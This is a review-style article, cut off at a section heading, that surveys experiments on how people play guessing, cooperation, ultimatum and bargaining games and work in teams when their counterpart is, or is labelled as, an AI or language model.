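In the guessing game, each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be around 50, so a good guess is about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out will choose about 22, and one who expects them to go a step further will choose about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero, the game's equilibrium. Most people stop after a step or two, so a low number suggests a player expects careful reasoning from the others.

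In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play in groups of three for a £3 prize, split in a tie. The students played against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The numbers they chose averaged 29 against people and 23 against the models (p = 0.004). Three students chose zero against people, and 11 did so against the models.

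The students who chose zero seem to have thought highly of the models. Six of the 11 said the models could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that everyone would share the prize. The instructions called the models "advanced", which may have encouraged such beliefs. People may respond similarly to human opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

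In fact, both models chose 50. If a student chose x, the target was two-thirds of (x + 50 + 50)/3, or (2x + 200)/9:

| Student's number | Target | Student's distance from target | Models' distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 23 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 22.7 |
| 29 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 21.3 |
| 49 | 33.1 | 15.9 | 16.9 |

Any number below 50 won, so choosing 23, or even zero, instead of 29 made no difference to the outcome. The students moved closer to the textbook rational choice because they overestimated their opponents.

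The choice between zero and a higher number could matter against other opponents. The two models date from 2023, and more capable ones might well choose zero. A student who chose 23 against two zeros would lose, while one who chose zero would get a third of the prize. Against people, zero is often a bad choice. If the other two players choose 20 and 40, a player who chooses zero makes the target 13.3 and loses to the player who chose 20. A lower number is therefore a better decision only if the player correctly predicts what the opponents will choose.

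Practice may also explain part of the difference, because every student played against people before playing against the models. In one of the four sessions, students began with the version of the game used for the comparison. Without that session, the difference falls from 6 points to 4.1 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.153).

### Finding a program's fixed rule

People can gain from knowing that they face a machine if they look for a fixed rule in its behaviour. Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, tested this with a coin game. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices, so the safest strategy is to choose at random.

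The 85 students in the experiment each played 15 games of six rounds, and the last round of each game was worth 20 times as much as the others. They saw a video of their supposed opponent, which was a man, a laptop or one of two robots. The same program made the opponent's choices in every case.

In the first three games, the program followed a simple pattern for all six rounds, such as heads every time. From the fourth game on, it followed a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the valuable sixth round. Nearly everyone lost the sixth round the first time this happened. The program did this in every remaining game, so a student who expected it could win the sixth round each time.

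Students won this round less often when they thought they were playing the man than when they thought they were playing a robot or the laptop. Their win rates had not clearly differed in the first three games. Terada and Yamada argue that students expected a person who had tricked them once to change tactics again, so they played less predictably to protect themselves, but that they expected a machine to keep following its rule and took advantage of that.

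The benefit was to the students' own payoff, and it could be large. A player who chooses at random wins half of the sixth rounds and breaks even on them. A player who wins three-quarters of them gains an average of 10 points per game from them, compared with the one point at stake in an ordinary round.

But students who trusted the machine to be predictable did better only because it was predictable. If the program had detected students who expected the trick and then returned to the original pattern, the cautious students would have lost less. Many current AI systems can adapt in this way, so the same belief could now lead to worse decisions. The videos also differed in more than the label, and a human face may have distracted students or made them more wary.

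### Following the crowd

A label can also change what people believe about their opponents without changing how they themselves play. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025), 1,997 UK residents each played 11 rounds against 20 bots. The instructions called the opponents "bots" for half of the participants and "players" for the rest, and were otherwise identical. The bots followed a script regardless of what the participant did, so only the label could cause a difference between the two groups.

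In each round, everyone chose between two options, A and B. A person who chose A earned 6 points for every bot that chose A and 4 for every bot that chose B. A person who chose B earned 10 points for every bot that chose A and none for those that chose B. When two bots chose A, choosing A earned 84 points and choosing B earned 20. When 18 bots chose A, choosing A earned 116 and choosing B earned 180. Choosing the option less popular among the bots therefore always earned more points.

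The share of bots choosing A rose steadily from 10% to 90%, so people who wanted to earn more should have switched from A to B halfway through. About half of the participants did move towards B. But 30% moved towards A as it became more popular and earned fewer points as a result, and the rest didn't change how often they chose A.

Calling the opponents bots made almost no difference to any of this. The two groups chose A at rates that differed by about 1% and took about the same time to decide, so there was no sign that people tried less against bots. People had noticed the label, though, because the two groups afterwards explained their opponents' choices differently.

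With nearly 2,000 participants, the study would very probably have detected a difference of 10%, the smallest that Verginer and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. It can't rule out a difference of a few percentage points. The contrast between the labels was also weaker than in most experiments, since "players" does not clearly mean people. The researchers had made the payoffs hard to understand so that participants would look to others for guidance, and people who are struggling with the rules may not think much about who the others are.

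Performance also stayed about the same in a simplified poker game. In *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition*, Piva, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had 20 pairs of people play each other and, separately, a computer. One player received a high or low card and could bet or fold. If they bet, the other had to guess whether it was a bluff. People finished with an average of 27.1 points against each other and 28.2 against the computer.

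The similar scores are weaker evidence than they look. The computer played a fixed optimal strategy, which in a bluffing game usually leaves the opponent with several choices that earn about the same, so people could have played differently against the computer without scoring differently. Their betting is more informative, because they bet about as often, and as quickly, against both opponents. The one difference was that the opponent's previous decision influenced them more when the opponent was a person (a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.07). But the two opponents did play differently, so the label may not have caused this difference.

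### The prisoner's dilemma with labelled partners

Cooperation is harder to judge than a guess or a bet, because a player's own payoff and the joint payoff can conflict. The table adds mutual defection to the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma:

| Your choice | Partner's choice | Your own payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
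| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

In a single round, defecting is the better decision when nobody collects the partner's points. In a repeated game, though, a partner that retaliates can leave both players with 1 point per round instead of 3.

The ten-point drop in cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found when they described a partner as a bot appeared after the first round, in which the label made no clear difference. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with supposed bots than with supposed humans, even when the partner had made the same choices up to then. The gap lasted through round 50.

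The bots' own learning may explain part of the ten-point gap and may have helped to keep it open. Each bot had a target payoff, initially the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation brings. When people defected, the bot gradually lowered its target, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation again. People defected more when they knew they were playing a bot, so those bots lowered their targets further, which may have given people even less reason to cooperate.

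This probably cost people money as well as lowering the joint payoff, since those who cooperated more earned more. That correlation could be partly due to luck with partners, because a cooperative partner both encourages cooperation and makes it profitable. But the bots were built to reward cooperation and punish long runs of defection, so there is good reason to think cooperating with them earned people more.

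Another 190 participants, who knew they were playing a bot, first read that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. They cooperated no more than participants who hadn't read this. Those who read it may not have believed it, or their behaviour may not have depended much on what they thought would work best.

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds with each of three partners, described as a human, a program following rules written by experts, and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo made the choices for all three. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and in about 48% with each of the other two. They also took 14% longer to decide with the supposed human than with the partner labelled a language model, and 21% longer than with the one labelled a rule-based program.

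The quicker decisions could mean that people made less effort to understand a machine, although Verginer and colleagues found no such difference in a much larger sample. People could also have decided faster because they thought there was less to understand, especially in a program that follows fixed rules.

The average gap in cooperation came mainly from men. They cooperated in 58% of rounds with the supposed human, 51% with the language model and 42% with the rule-based program. Women cooperated with the rule-based program in 53% of rounds, slightly more than with the supposed human, where the averages imply a rate of roughly 50%. The sample had only 15 men and 15 women, so a larger study is needed to confirm this pattern.

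### When ChatGPT decides for another person

In many experiments, nobody receives the machine's earnings, so people may reasonably ignore them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* avoided this problem by having ChatGPT decide for real participants, who kept the money. The 2,905 people in the main experiment played several one-round games. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, each person made one choice in case their partner decided personally and another in case ChatGPT decided for the partner.

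People cooperated and trusted less when ChatGPT decided. Whether this was a mistake depends on the game. ChatGPT always cooperated in two of them:

1. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors earned 3 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 1.
2. In the *stag hunt*, two cooperators earned 8 each and two defectors earned 4 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 1. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

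In a third game, the *trust game*, the first player could send 2 points to the second. The experimenters tripled them, and the second player decided how many of the 6 points to send back.

The last two columns of the table below, calculated from these rules, show how the drop in cooperation or trust changed average payoffs when ChatGPT was the partner.

| Game | Cooperated or trusted when partner decided | When ChatGPT decided | Effect of the drop on own payoff | Effect on joint payoff |
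|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Stag hunt | 76% | 70% | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| Trust game (first player) | 74% | 62% | Depends on what ChatGPT sent back | −0.48 |

The stag hunt is the clearest case of a worse decision. A person who defected against ChatGPT earned 5 points instead of 8, and left the person behind ChatGPT with 7 fewer. People probably defected because they doubted that ChatGPT would cooperate. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, but ChatGPT always cooperated in this game.

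In the prisoner's dilemma, people who defected against ChatGPT earned 8 points instead of 5, so the same distrust raised their own payoff and lowered the payoff of the person ChatGPT represented. Petrova (2026) wrote in a news report on the experiment, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, that people's hesitance led to a financial loss for both players. This is true of the stag hunt but not of the prisoner's dilemma.

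The researchers' main result is that people's choices scored lower on a "payoff index" when ChatGPT decided (0.65, compared with 0.69). This index counts every cooperative or trusting choice as an improvement, whoever receives the money, so it is closer to measuring how much people's choices tend to help the pair than how much they earn themselves.

The index may also count some sensible choices as losses. In one game, two players earned more if they named the same planet from a list of five. The most popular answer was Earth, which 69% of people chose when the partner decided and 60% chose when ChatGPT did. The index treats the drop as a loss, but ChatGPT rarely chose Earth, so avoiding it wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the trust game, ChatGPT tended to send little back, so people who kept their points may have protected themselves.

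Involving ChatGPT still raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, compared with games between people alone. ChatGPT cooperated so much more than people that this outweighed the harm done by labelling it as an AI. Something similar happened with the learning bots in 2019.

The drop disappeared when people knew only that their partner *might* have handed the decision to ChatGPT. They behaved as they did with a human, even though they expected many partners to do this. Participants handed over 41% of decisions. Similarly, just mentioning a possible human raised bids in Ferraz and Houf's auction. People may give a partner the benefit of the doubt as long as a person could be making the decision.

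Part of the difference could instead come from how the experiment asked for decisions. People who knew when ChatGPT was deciding were asked for separate answers for the human and for ChatGPT, which may have suggested that the answers should differ, while people who didn't know gave only one answer. Asking each person about only the human or only ChatGPT would test this.

It is also unclear how long the distrust would last. People received no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn how cooperative ChatGPT was. Those who had used ChatGPT before reacted about as badly as those who hadn't, but using it to write or answer questions reveals little about how it plays a stag hunt. The experiment used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and people may have different expectations of current systems.

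### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

A person may defect against a machine because they fear it will defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to profit. The second player in a trust game has no reason for that fear, because the first player has already chosen. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

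Choosing the 100 points raises the second player's payoff by 30 and lowers the joint payoff by 40. This choice can't be a precaution against the partner, so it shows how much the second player cares about the partner's payoff or about repaying the partner's trust.

Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan to play this game or a prisoner's dilemma once, with either a human or an AI partner, and compared them with 604 people in the United States who had played the same games in an earlier study. The Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans. They had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, so distrust doesn't explain the gap well. They said they felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine.

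In Japan, people cooperated equally with AI and human partners and felt much the same about exploiting either. This shows that people don't always treat a partner worse when they know it is an AI. Karpus and colleagues had predicted that Japanese participants would also take advantage of the AI, though perhaps less than Americans did. Culture is a plausible reason for the difference between the two groups, but they also came from different recruitment websites and took part at different times.

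Whether exploiting a machine is a bad decision depends on who loses by it. If nobody receives the AI's points, the American players earned more and no person lost anything. But many machines act for people. Karpus and colleagues give the example of two cars meeting on a narrow stretch of road, where one driver can push ahead if they expect the other to slow down. A driver who does this to an automated car saves time by delaying its passengers.

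Cooperative machines can also benefit the people in a group without making the group more successful. *The art of compensation* describes an earlier experiment on a "collective-risk" problem, in which a group is likely to suffer a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. Groups of three people and three AI agents, of a kind that had succeeded at this before, avoided the loss no more often than all-human groups. But the people in the mixed groups earned more on average, probably because they contributed less and left more of the cost to the agents.

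### Agents that get as much cooperation as people

People may cooperate more with a machine if it is less generous. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, recruited 1,152 students in China for prisoner's dilemma games. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played only with other students, and others only with agents based on GPT-4. The main results come from students who knew whether their partners were students or AI agents.

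The researchers gave each agent one of three personalities. "Cooperative" agents tried to help their partner and always cooperated. "Selfish" agents tried to maximise their own score and usually defected. "Fair" agents balanced their own interests against the pair's, with slightly more weight on their own. They usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise to.

Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with the selfish ones. All the agents had the same label, "intelligent machines", so the differences in cooperation between agents are opponent effects.

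Self-interest alone can't explain why the fair agents did better than the cooperative ones. Defecting always earned a student more in the round itself, and because partners changed every round, nobody could reward or punish the student later. Students who cooperated with a fair agent decided worse than those who exploited a cooperative one if judged by their own payoff, but better if judged by the joint payoff.

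Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents behaved more like people, who are usually willing to cooperate, but not unconditionally. Students may therefore have applied the same norms to them as to each other. Students' estimates of how other participants behaved are consistent with this idea. Those who played with fair agents expected the most cooperation from others in the same position, while those who played with cooperative agents were divided about whether others would return the agents' cooperation or exploit it. But students gave these estimates after the games, so their own choices could have shaped them.

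The label may still have mattered even though cooperation rates were equal. Fair agents differed from human partners in both label and behaviour, so their better conduct could have hidden a penalty for being a machine. The messages give some sign of this, because students more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents than with each other, but then broke a larger share of those promises.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which students knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". If the label had greatly reduced cooperation with the fair agents, removing it should have led students to cooperate more with them than with human partners. The main results stayed the same, which suggests that any remaining penalty was small.

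## Bargaining and negotiation

An AI label can get a bargainer a worse deal without harming the person it bargains with. Suppose a seller who would charge a person $100 asks for $120 because she thinks the buyer is a bot. If the buyer pays, she does better because of the label. The label has made her decide worse only if the buyer walks away from a deal that would have profited her, or if she accepts a lower price from a bot than she could have got. Many bargaining experiments mainly report how people treat the machine, so finding out whether those people bargained well often takes some extra calculation.

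### Lower earnings for players labelled AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri used only human players in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Their 2,234 participants, recruited online in the United States, each played ten rounds with the same two opponents. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but nobody saw their own label. Only 9% said afterwards that they had doubted whether the "AI" players were really AI.

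In each round, the three players had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two of them could decide the outcome by choosing the same division and holding it for ten seconds. The third could join them or stay out and earn nothing. Each point was worth 25.5p at the start of the round and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing.

In groups that contained both labels, "AI" players earned an average of 72.5p per round and "human" players 87.9p, a gap of about 18%. "AI" players were part of the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), and they got less when they were part of it (87.3p, compared with 99.6p). These smaller shares account for about 70% of the gap (12.3p in the roughly 86% of rounds in which players joined an agreement, or 10.6p per round), and more frequent exclusion accounts for the rest.

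The difference appeared in the first proposals. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each label offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players labelled AI made similar offers (3.23 and 2.58), as expected, since these people didn't know their own label. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it remained even when all three players accepted the same division.

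Some participants read that an AI player might be making decisions a person had delegated to it. Godazgar and colleagues expected this to reduce the gap, but it was 14.8p with this description and 16.0p when the AI supposedly acted on its own. The estimates are uncertain enough that a small reduction is still possible.

### What people earned against "AI" opponents

The 18% gap measures how people treated the players labelled AI. Whether people made worse decisions because they saw the label is a separate matter, and the better evidence is what they earned against opponents who carried it. This table gives average earnings per round, in pence:

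| Labels of the two opponents | Player labelled human | Player labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both human | 80.5 | 65.9 |
| One of each | 88.2 | 75.6 |
| Both AI | 87.3 | 76.8 |

Players earned more against two "AI" opponents than against two "human" ones, whatever their own label. This doesn't prove that the opponents' labels improved the players' decisions, because the opponents could see labels too. Two "AI" opponents may both favour a player labelled human, because that player is the only "human" either of them sees, and two "human" opponents may likewise disfavour the only "AI". To isolate the player's own decisions, an experiment would have to show the AI label to one player while the other two saw everybody as human.

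The same averages also give a rough joint payoff. The three players together earned about £2.42 per round when all were labelled human, the same when one was labelled AI, £2.39 when two were, and £2.30 when all three were. In mixed groups, the label mostly changed how the money was divided, not the total. The drop in the all-"AI" groups is about 5% and could be due to chance, but higher demands could plausibly explain it. In their first proposals, players in those groups claimed about 6.7 of the 12 points for themselves, compared with 6.0 in the all-"human" groups. Provisional deals between two "AI" players also broke down more often than deals between two "humans" (18.0% and 13.4%). If everyone asks for more because they think little of the others' claims, agreement may take longer, which makes every point worth less.

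Two-player deals show more directly how well individuals bargained. Among players who faced one opponent of each label, those who made a deal with the "AI" kept 5.37 points on average, while those who made one with the "human" kept 5.26. (Both averages are below 6, half of the total, presumably because some divisions set aside points for a third player who then didn't join.) After adjustment, players kept 0.18 points more in deals with an "AI", with an interval from −0.03 to 0.39, so the difference could be due to chance. If the label had made people bargain worse, they should have kept less with an "AI", but for completed deals the interval includes a loss of at most 0.03 points.

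But those deals may not be representative of the choices people had. Suppose that in each round a player can settle with a "human" opponent and keep 5 points, or with an "AI" opponent and keep 5.5 in some rounds and 6 in others. A player who is reluctant to deal with an AI might do so only for 6 points and otherwise settle with the human. This player's deals would average 6 points with AI partners and 5 with human partners, even though the player lost half a point in every round where the AI would have conceded 5.5.

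Players may have missed better deals by avoiding opponents labelled AI. When players labelled human made a two-player deal, they made it with the opponent labelled human 63% of the time. Players labelled AI showed little preference (53%). But a deal takes two people, so we can't tell from these percentages who avoided whom, and there is no record of what the rejected partner would eventually have accepted. Nearly every round ended in a deal, so any loss would come from choosing the wrong partner rather than from failing to agree.

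### Low offers from a computer

The *ultimatum game* makes a bad decision easier to identify. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about their own earnings would accept any offer above zero. In practice, most proposers offer 40–50% of the money, and responders tend to reject offers below 30%, according to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*.

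One reason to reject a low offer is to punish the proposer, even if the responder loses points too. Punishing a computer that has no use for money achieves nothing. A responder who accepts 2 of 10 points from a computer, but would have rejected the same offer from a person, earns 2 more points as a result of being told the proposer is a computer.

Researchers have long regarded it as normal that people typically accept more unfair offers when they know they face a computer. *Influences of State and Trait Affect on Behavior, Feedback-Related Negativity, and P3b* describes an experiment in which participants responded to 360 offers to split 10 cents, believing that real people had made them. Because participants might have accepted more unfair offers if they had known they faced a computer, the researchers paid everyone €18, the most anyone could have earned, instead of their actual winnings.

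The effect does not always appear, however. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* added a third player who received a share but had no say. Responders accepted 53% of offers from a computer and 52% of offers from people. The largest difference was for offers fair to the responder but unfair to the third player, which had a median acceptance rate of 67% when they came from computers and 52% when they came from people. Responders who reject such an offer lose their own fair share and don't help the third player, who also gets nothing.

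More recent experiments with AI give mixed results, and some contradict earlier findings. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its gains or came without an explanation. In a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person, which lowers their own payoff, and reported more negative emotions after unfair offers. But they were less likely to reject advantageous offers from an AI, which raises their payoff.

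*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) points out that people may excuse a low offer from a language model because the model might not know what humans consider fair, or they may see the offer as an attempt to exploit them. The second interpretation seems more natural for a system that talks and may be working for somebody than for the simple computer players of older experiments. This could explain why some newer results differ, although the experiments also differ in their rules.

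The ultimatum game was also one of the five games in which ChatGPT made decisions for real participants. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier version of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, reports that people offered less when ChatGPT would respond and demanded slightly more when ChatGPT made the offer. Both changes make rejection more likely, and the researchers estimated that together they lowered the expected payoffs of the proposer and the responder by about 10% each. The smallest offer people would accept rose by only 0.05, or 3% of a standard deviation, so the lower offers must have caused most of the loss in payoffs.

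A loss to both sides is stronger evidence of worse decisions than the 18% gap in the three-player game, where most of what one person lost went to another. But a proposer who offers less to an AI loses money only if the AI rejects the offer. If the AI accepts anything above zero, the same low offer would be the best choice.

### Three rounds of offers with GPT-5.4

Real bargaining usually allows a counteroffer. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points in a game with up to three stages. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. With each new stage, the first player's points keep only 60% of their value and the second player's only 40%. If both players care only about points, the best opening offer follows from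 working backwards:

1. In the third stage, the second player gets nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep all 100 points.
2. For the first player, 100 points in the third stage are worth 60 in the second. The second player therefore has to offer 60 in the second stage and can keep 40.
3. For the second player, 40 points in the second stage are worth 16 in the first. The first player therefore needs to offer only 16 at the start.

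People who knew they faced another person offered 41.7 points on average, while those who knew they faced the language model GPT-5.4 offered 38.2. This gap did not clearly change with experience. Hardly anyone offered as little as the calculated best choice, but offers to the AI were closer to it. Participants facing the AI were also somewhat more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept, although this difference was only marginally significant.

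Human responders accepted offers below 50 about equally often from a person (85%) and from GPT-5.4 (86%). The model nearly always offered 40. Responders couldn't gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points in the second stage would be worth only 40 to them. Yet people refused 18 of the model's 130 opening offers, and each time they proposed a division that would have earned them less than the offer they had refused. When the proposer was a person, they made such a counteroffer after 11 of 15 refusals.

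These refusals were mistakes if judged by people's own payoffs, but the AI label doesn't explain them well, since people were about as likely to refuse unequal offers from each other. Experience seems to have helped people more against GPT-5.4, since in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept unequal offers from it than from humans. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with it. The model kept no memory between rounds, so refusing a poor offer couldn't teach it to make a better one. Refusing might be worth the lost payoff with a system that does learn from refusals.

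Overall, people earned slightly more against the AI:

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| People's payoff when they moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| People's payoff when they moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| Games that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% |

Participants moved first in half of their games, so their average payoff was about 46.5 points against GPT-5.4 and 44.7 against a person. Most of this advantage seems to come from GPT-5.4's generous counteroffers rather than from the AI label. By a rough calculation, agreements in the first stage earned the first player about 51 points per game against either opponent. The difference arose after a refusal, when GPT-5.4 made counteroffers that averaged 58 points, whereas 11 of the 15 human pairs that failed to agree in the first stage never reached an agreement.

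In a third version, points that the AI earned could be paid to another participant. People then accepted 98% of unequal offers from GPT-5.4, up from 86%, and earned more as responders (40.2 points). But they offered the AI no more than before (38.3 points). This fits the three-player game, in which "AI" players fared about as badly when they supposedly represented a person as when they did not. Knowing that a person stands to gain may make people less willing to destroy the AI's earnings without making them more willing to share their own. Accepting more offers without offering more raises the bargainer's own payoff, although Ozkes and colleagues found people more willing to give up earnings when an algorithm's gains went to a human.

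### Giving up money to avoid an AI

Some people avoid bargaining with an AI even when they expect avoiding it to leave them worse off. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders in an ultimatum game choose as their opponent a person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a person who took no part. Most responders in the 480-participant experiment chose a human opponent. They also demanded more before making a deal with the AI.

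Erlei and colleagues paid participants for accurate predictions of what each opponent would offer, which let the researchers compare each participant's choice of opponent with what that participant expected to earn. Most responders who expected to earn the most from a human chose a human, but those who expected to earn the most from the autonomous AI overwhelmingly avoided it.

These people chose worse, judged by their own payoff. Mistaken expectations may explain the worse choices in the guessing game and the stag hunt, but they don't here, because people acted against their own forecasts. The choice may still have been reasonable for someone willing to pay a little to deal with a person, just as a customer may prefer a shop with staff to a cheaper one without. The experiment shows that people paid for this preference, but not whether they would have regretted it.

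How much people lose outside the laboratory depends on their alternatives. A shopper who refuses to haggle with a bot may lose a discount, while a supplier whose largest customer buys only through an AI system would lose that customer by refusing to deal with it. It is also unclear whether people keep avoiding AI systems after dealing with ones that treat them well. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, an experiment cited by Godazgar and colleagues, found that the effect of disclosure on people's choice of partner changed as they gained experience.

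### Negotiating in words with a language model

In most real negotiations, the parties can do more than propose a number. They can explain what they want, apply pressure, or trade a lower price for faster payment. Current AI systems are strongest in this kind of negotiation, which makes it harder to tell whether people get poor results because they know their counterpart is an AI or because the model is a skilled negotiator.

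In *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation exercises from a business-school course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had a semester of instruction and some coaching just before the task. Stronger models have appeared since. Anthropic ran a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold goods for people, using its leading model of the time for some and its smallest for others. The stronger model got better deals, and people with the weaker one didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Only agents bargained, so the difference in deals can't have come from people reacting to an AI counterpart. Someone who gets a poor price from a capable model may likewise have faced a better negotiator, and might have got the same price without knowing it was an AI.

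How well people do when negotiating with an AI can also depend on a few lines of its instructions. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) had business students and professional negotiators play suppliers and negotiate by text with a ChatGPT-based buyer. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when it was instructed to compete than when it was instructed to collaborate. Suppliers trusted the competitive version less and were less keen to deal with it again, but they matched its insistent language more closely. Everyone negotiated with a chatbot, so these differences reflect how the opponent behaved, not the effect of knowing it was an AI.

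Negotiators can also reach similar joint gains by bargaining differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people and several language models play the same multi-player bargaining games in separate groups. The groups of people and the groups of models created similar total gains, but according to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Because people and models never played together, the experiment can't show how people would react to the models, whether or not they were labelled as AI.

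A few studies compare how people deal with an AI and with a human. Fu and colleagues review one by Chen and Huang (2026), in which people playing retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. In most versions, the results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. But when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers, the models secured higher prices than human suppliers had. The models may have exploited the retailers' position more consistently than people do, or the retailers may have pushed back less against a machine.

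Shen and Jin (2024), whom Fu and colleagues also review, offer some evidence that people push back less against algorithms. In imagined purchases, people adjusted their counteroffers less when the seller was an algorithm than when it was a person, because they thought the algorithm's price was more accurate and better informed. The effect was larger among participants from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. This is one of the few bargaining results that fit the idea that people overestimate machines, and it would cost buyers money if a seller's algorithm set its prices too high. But imagined purchases may exaggerate the effect, since nobody had to pay.

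*AI and Procurement* reports a field experiment with a trading company in which suppliers on an online platform quoted higher wholesale prices to chatbot buyers than to human ones, unless the buyer signalled that it was using a smart algorithm to select the supplier. The suppliers may have thought that a simple chatbot would be less likely to compare prices or bargain. If so, the higher quote was a risk, because a chatbot that collected quotes from fifty suppliers and took the lowest would buy from someone else.

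Few negotiation studies use a crossed design, which varies whether the counterpart is an AI separately from whether participants are told it is one. According to Vaccaro and Curhan, the evidence is mixed on how negotiating with an AI compares with negotiating with a person. They propose building agents with fixed levels of warmth and dominance and comparing how people and AI systems respond to them. An agent can stay friendly towards a hostile person and start the next negotiation unaffected by the last, which few human negotiators can do. Using such agents would help keep the counterpart's behaviour consistent, but researchers would still have to vary what participants are told about the counterpart to measure the effect of the AI label.

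Experiments would also need to control what the model is told about its counterpart. In the ultimatum games of *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, language models acting as proposers offered a large share of the total payoff, and an even larger share when the responder was human. A person bargaining with a model that is told its counterpart is human may therefore get better terms than another AI would. In a written negotiation, each side's replies also affect the other's. Someone who writes curtly because they think they are addressing a machine may get a curt answer, and the final price will reflect both. A person's opening message or first offer is a cleaner measure of the label's effect, because the model's behavior has not yet influenced it.

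## Teams with an AI member

Most teams share a single result, so treating a teammate badly usually hurts everyone, whereas in bargaining a person who treats a machine badly may keep more of the money. An AI label can still make a team perform worse by changing how its members work together. People may not share what they notice because they assume an AI already knows it or can't use it. They may accept its suggestions without checking them, or correct work that was already good. In tasks that depend on timing, they may be worse at predicting what it will do next.

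### The same teammate under two labels

In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave people an AI teammate and told some of them it was another person. The AI was good at the task for some participants and bad at it for others. People accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. Joint performance depended on how good the AI was, but knowing it was an AI had no significant effect on performance. The university's summary, *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, reports the same pattern across two experiments, one with chess puzzles and one in which people designed a truss (a framework of bars that can support a roof or bridge).

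The lack of a clear effect on joint performance fits the near-zero average across matched comparisons, and both may hide gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 of 100 puzzles, and one of them is right each time. The person accepts the AI's answer 20 times when they think the AI is human and 24 times when they know it is an AI. If the AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, the four extra acceptances should gain three puzzles and lose one, for a net gain of two puzzles in 100. If it is right in only a quarter, they should produce a net loss of two. These small effects would cancel out in an average across the two cases.

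When people believed the AI was human, they accepted its decisions less often, yet they rated the bad teammate as more competent and helpful. They also felt more time pressure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should be wary of passing off an AI as a person, since doing so made people less likely to accept its decisions and didn't improve the team's results.

### A pilot called Alice

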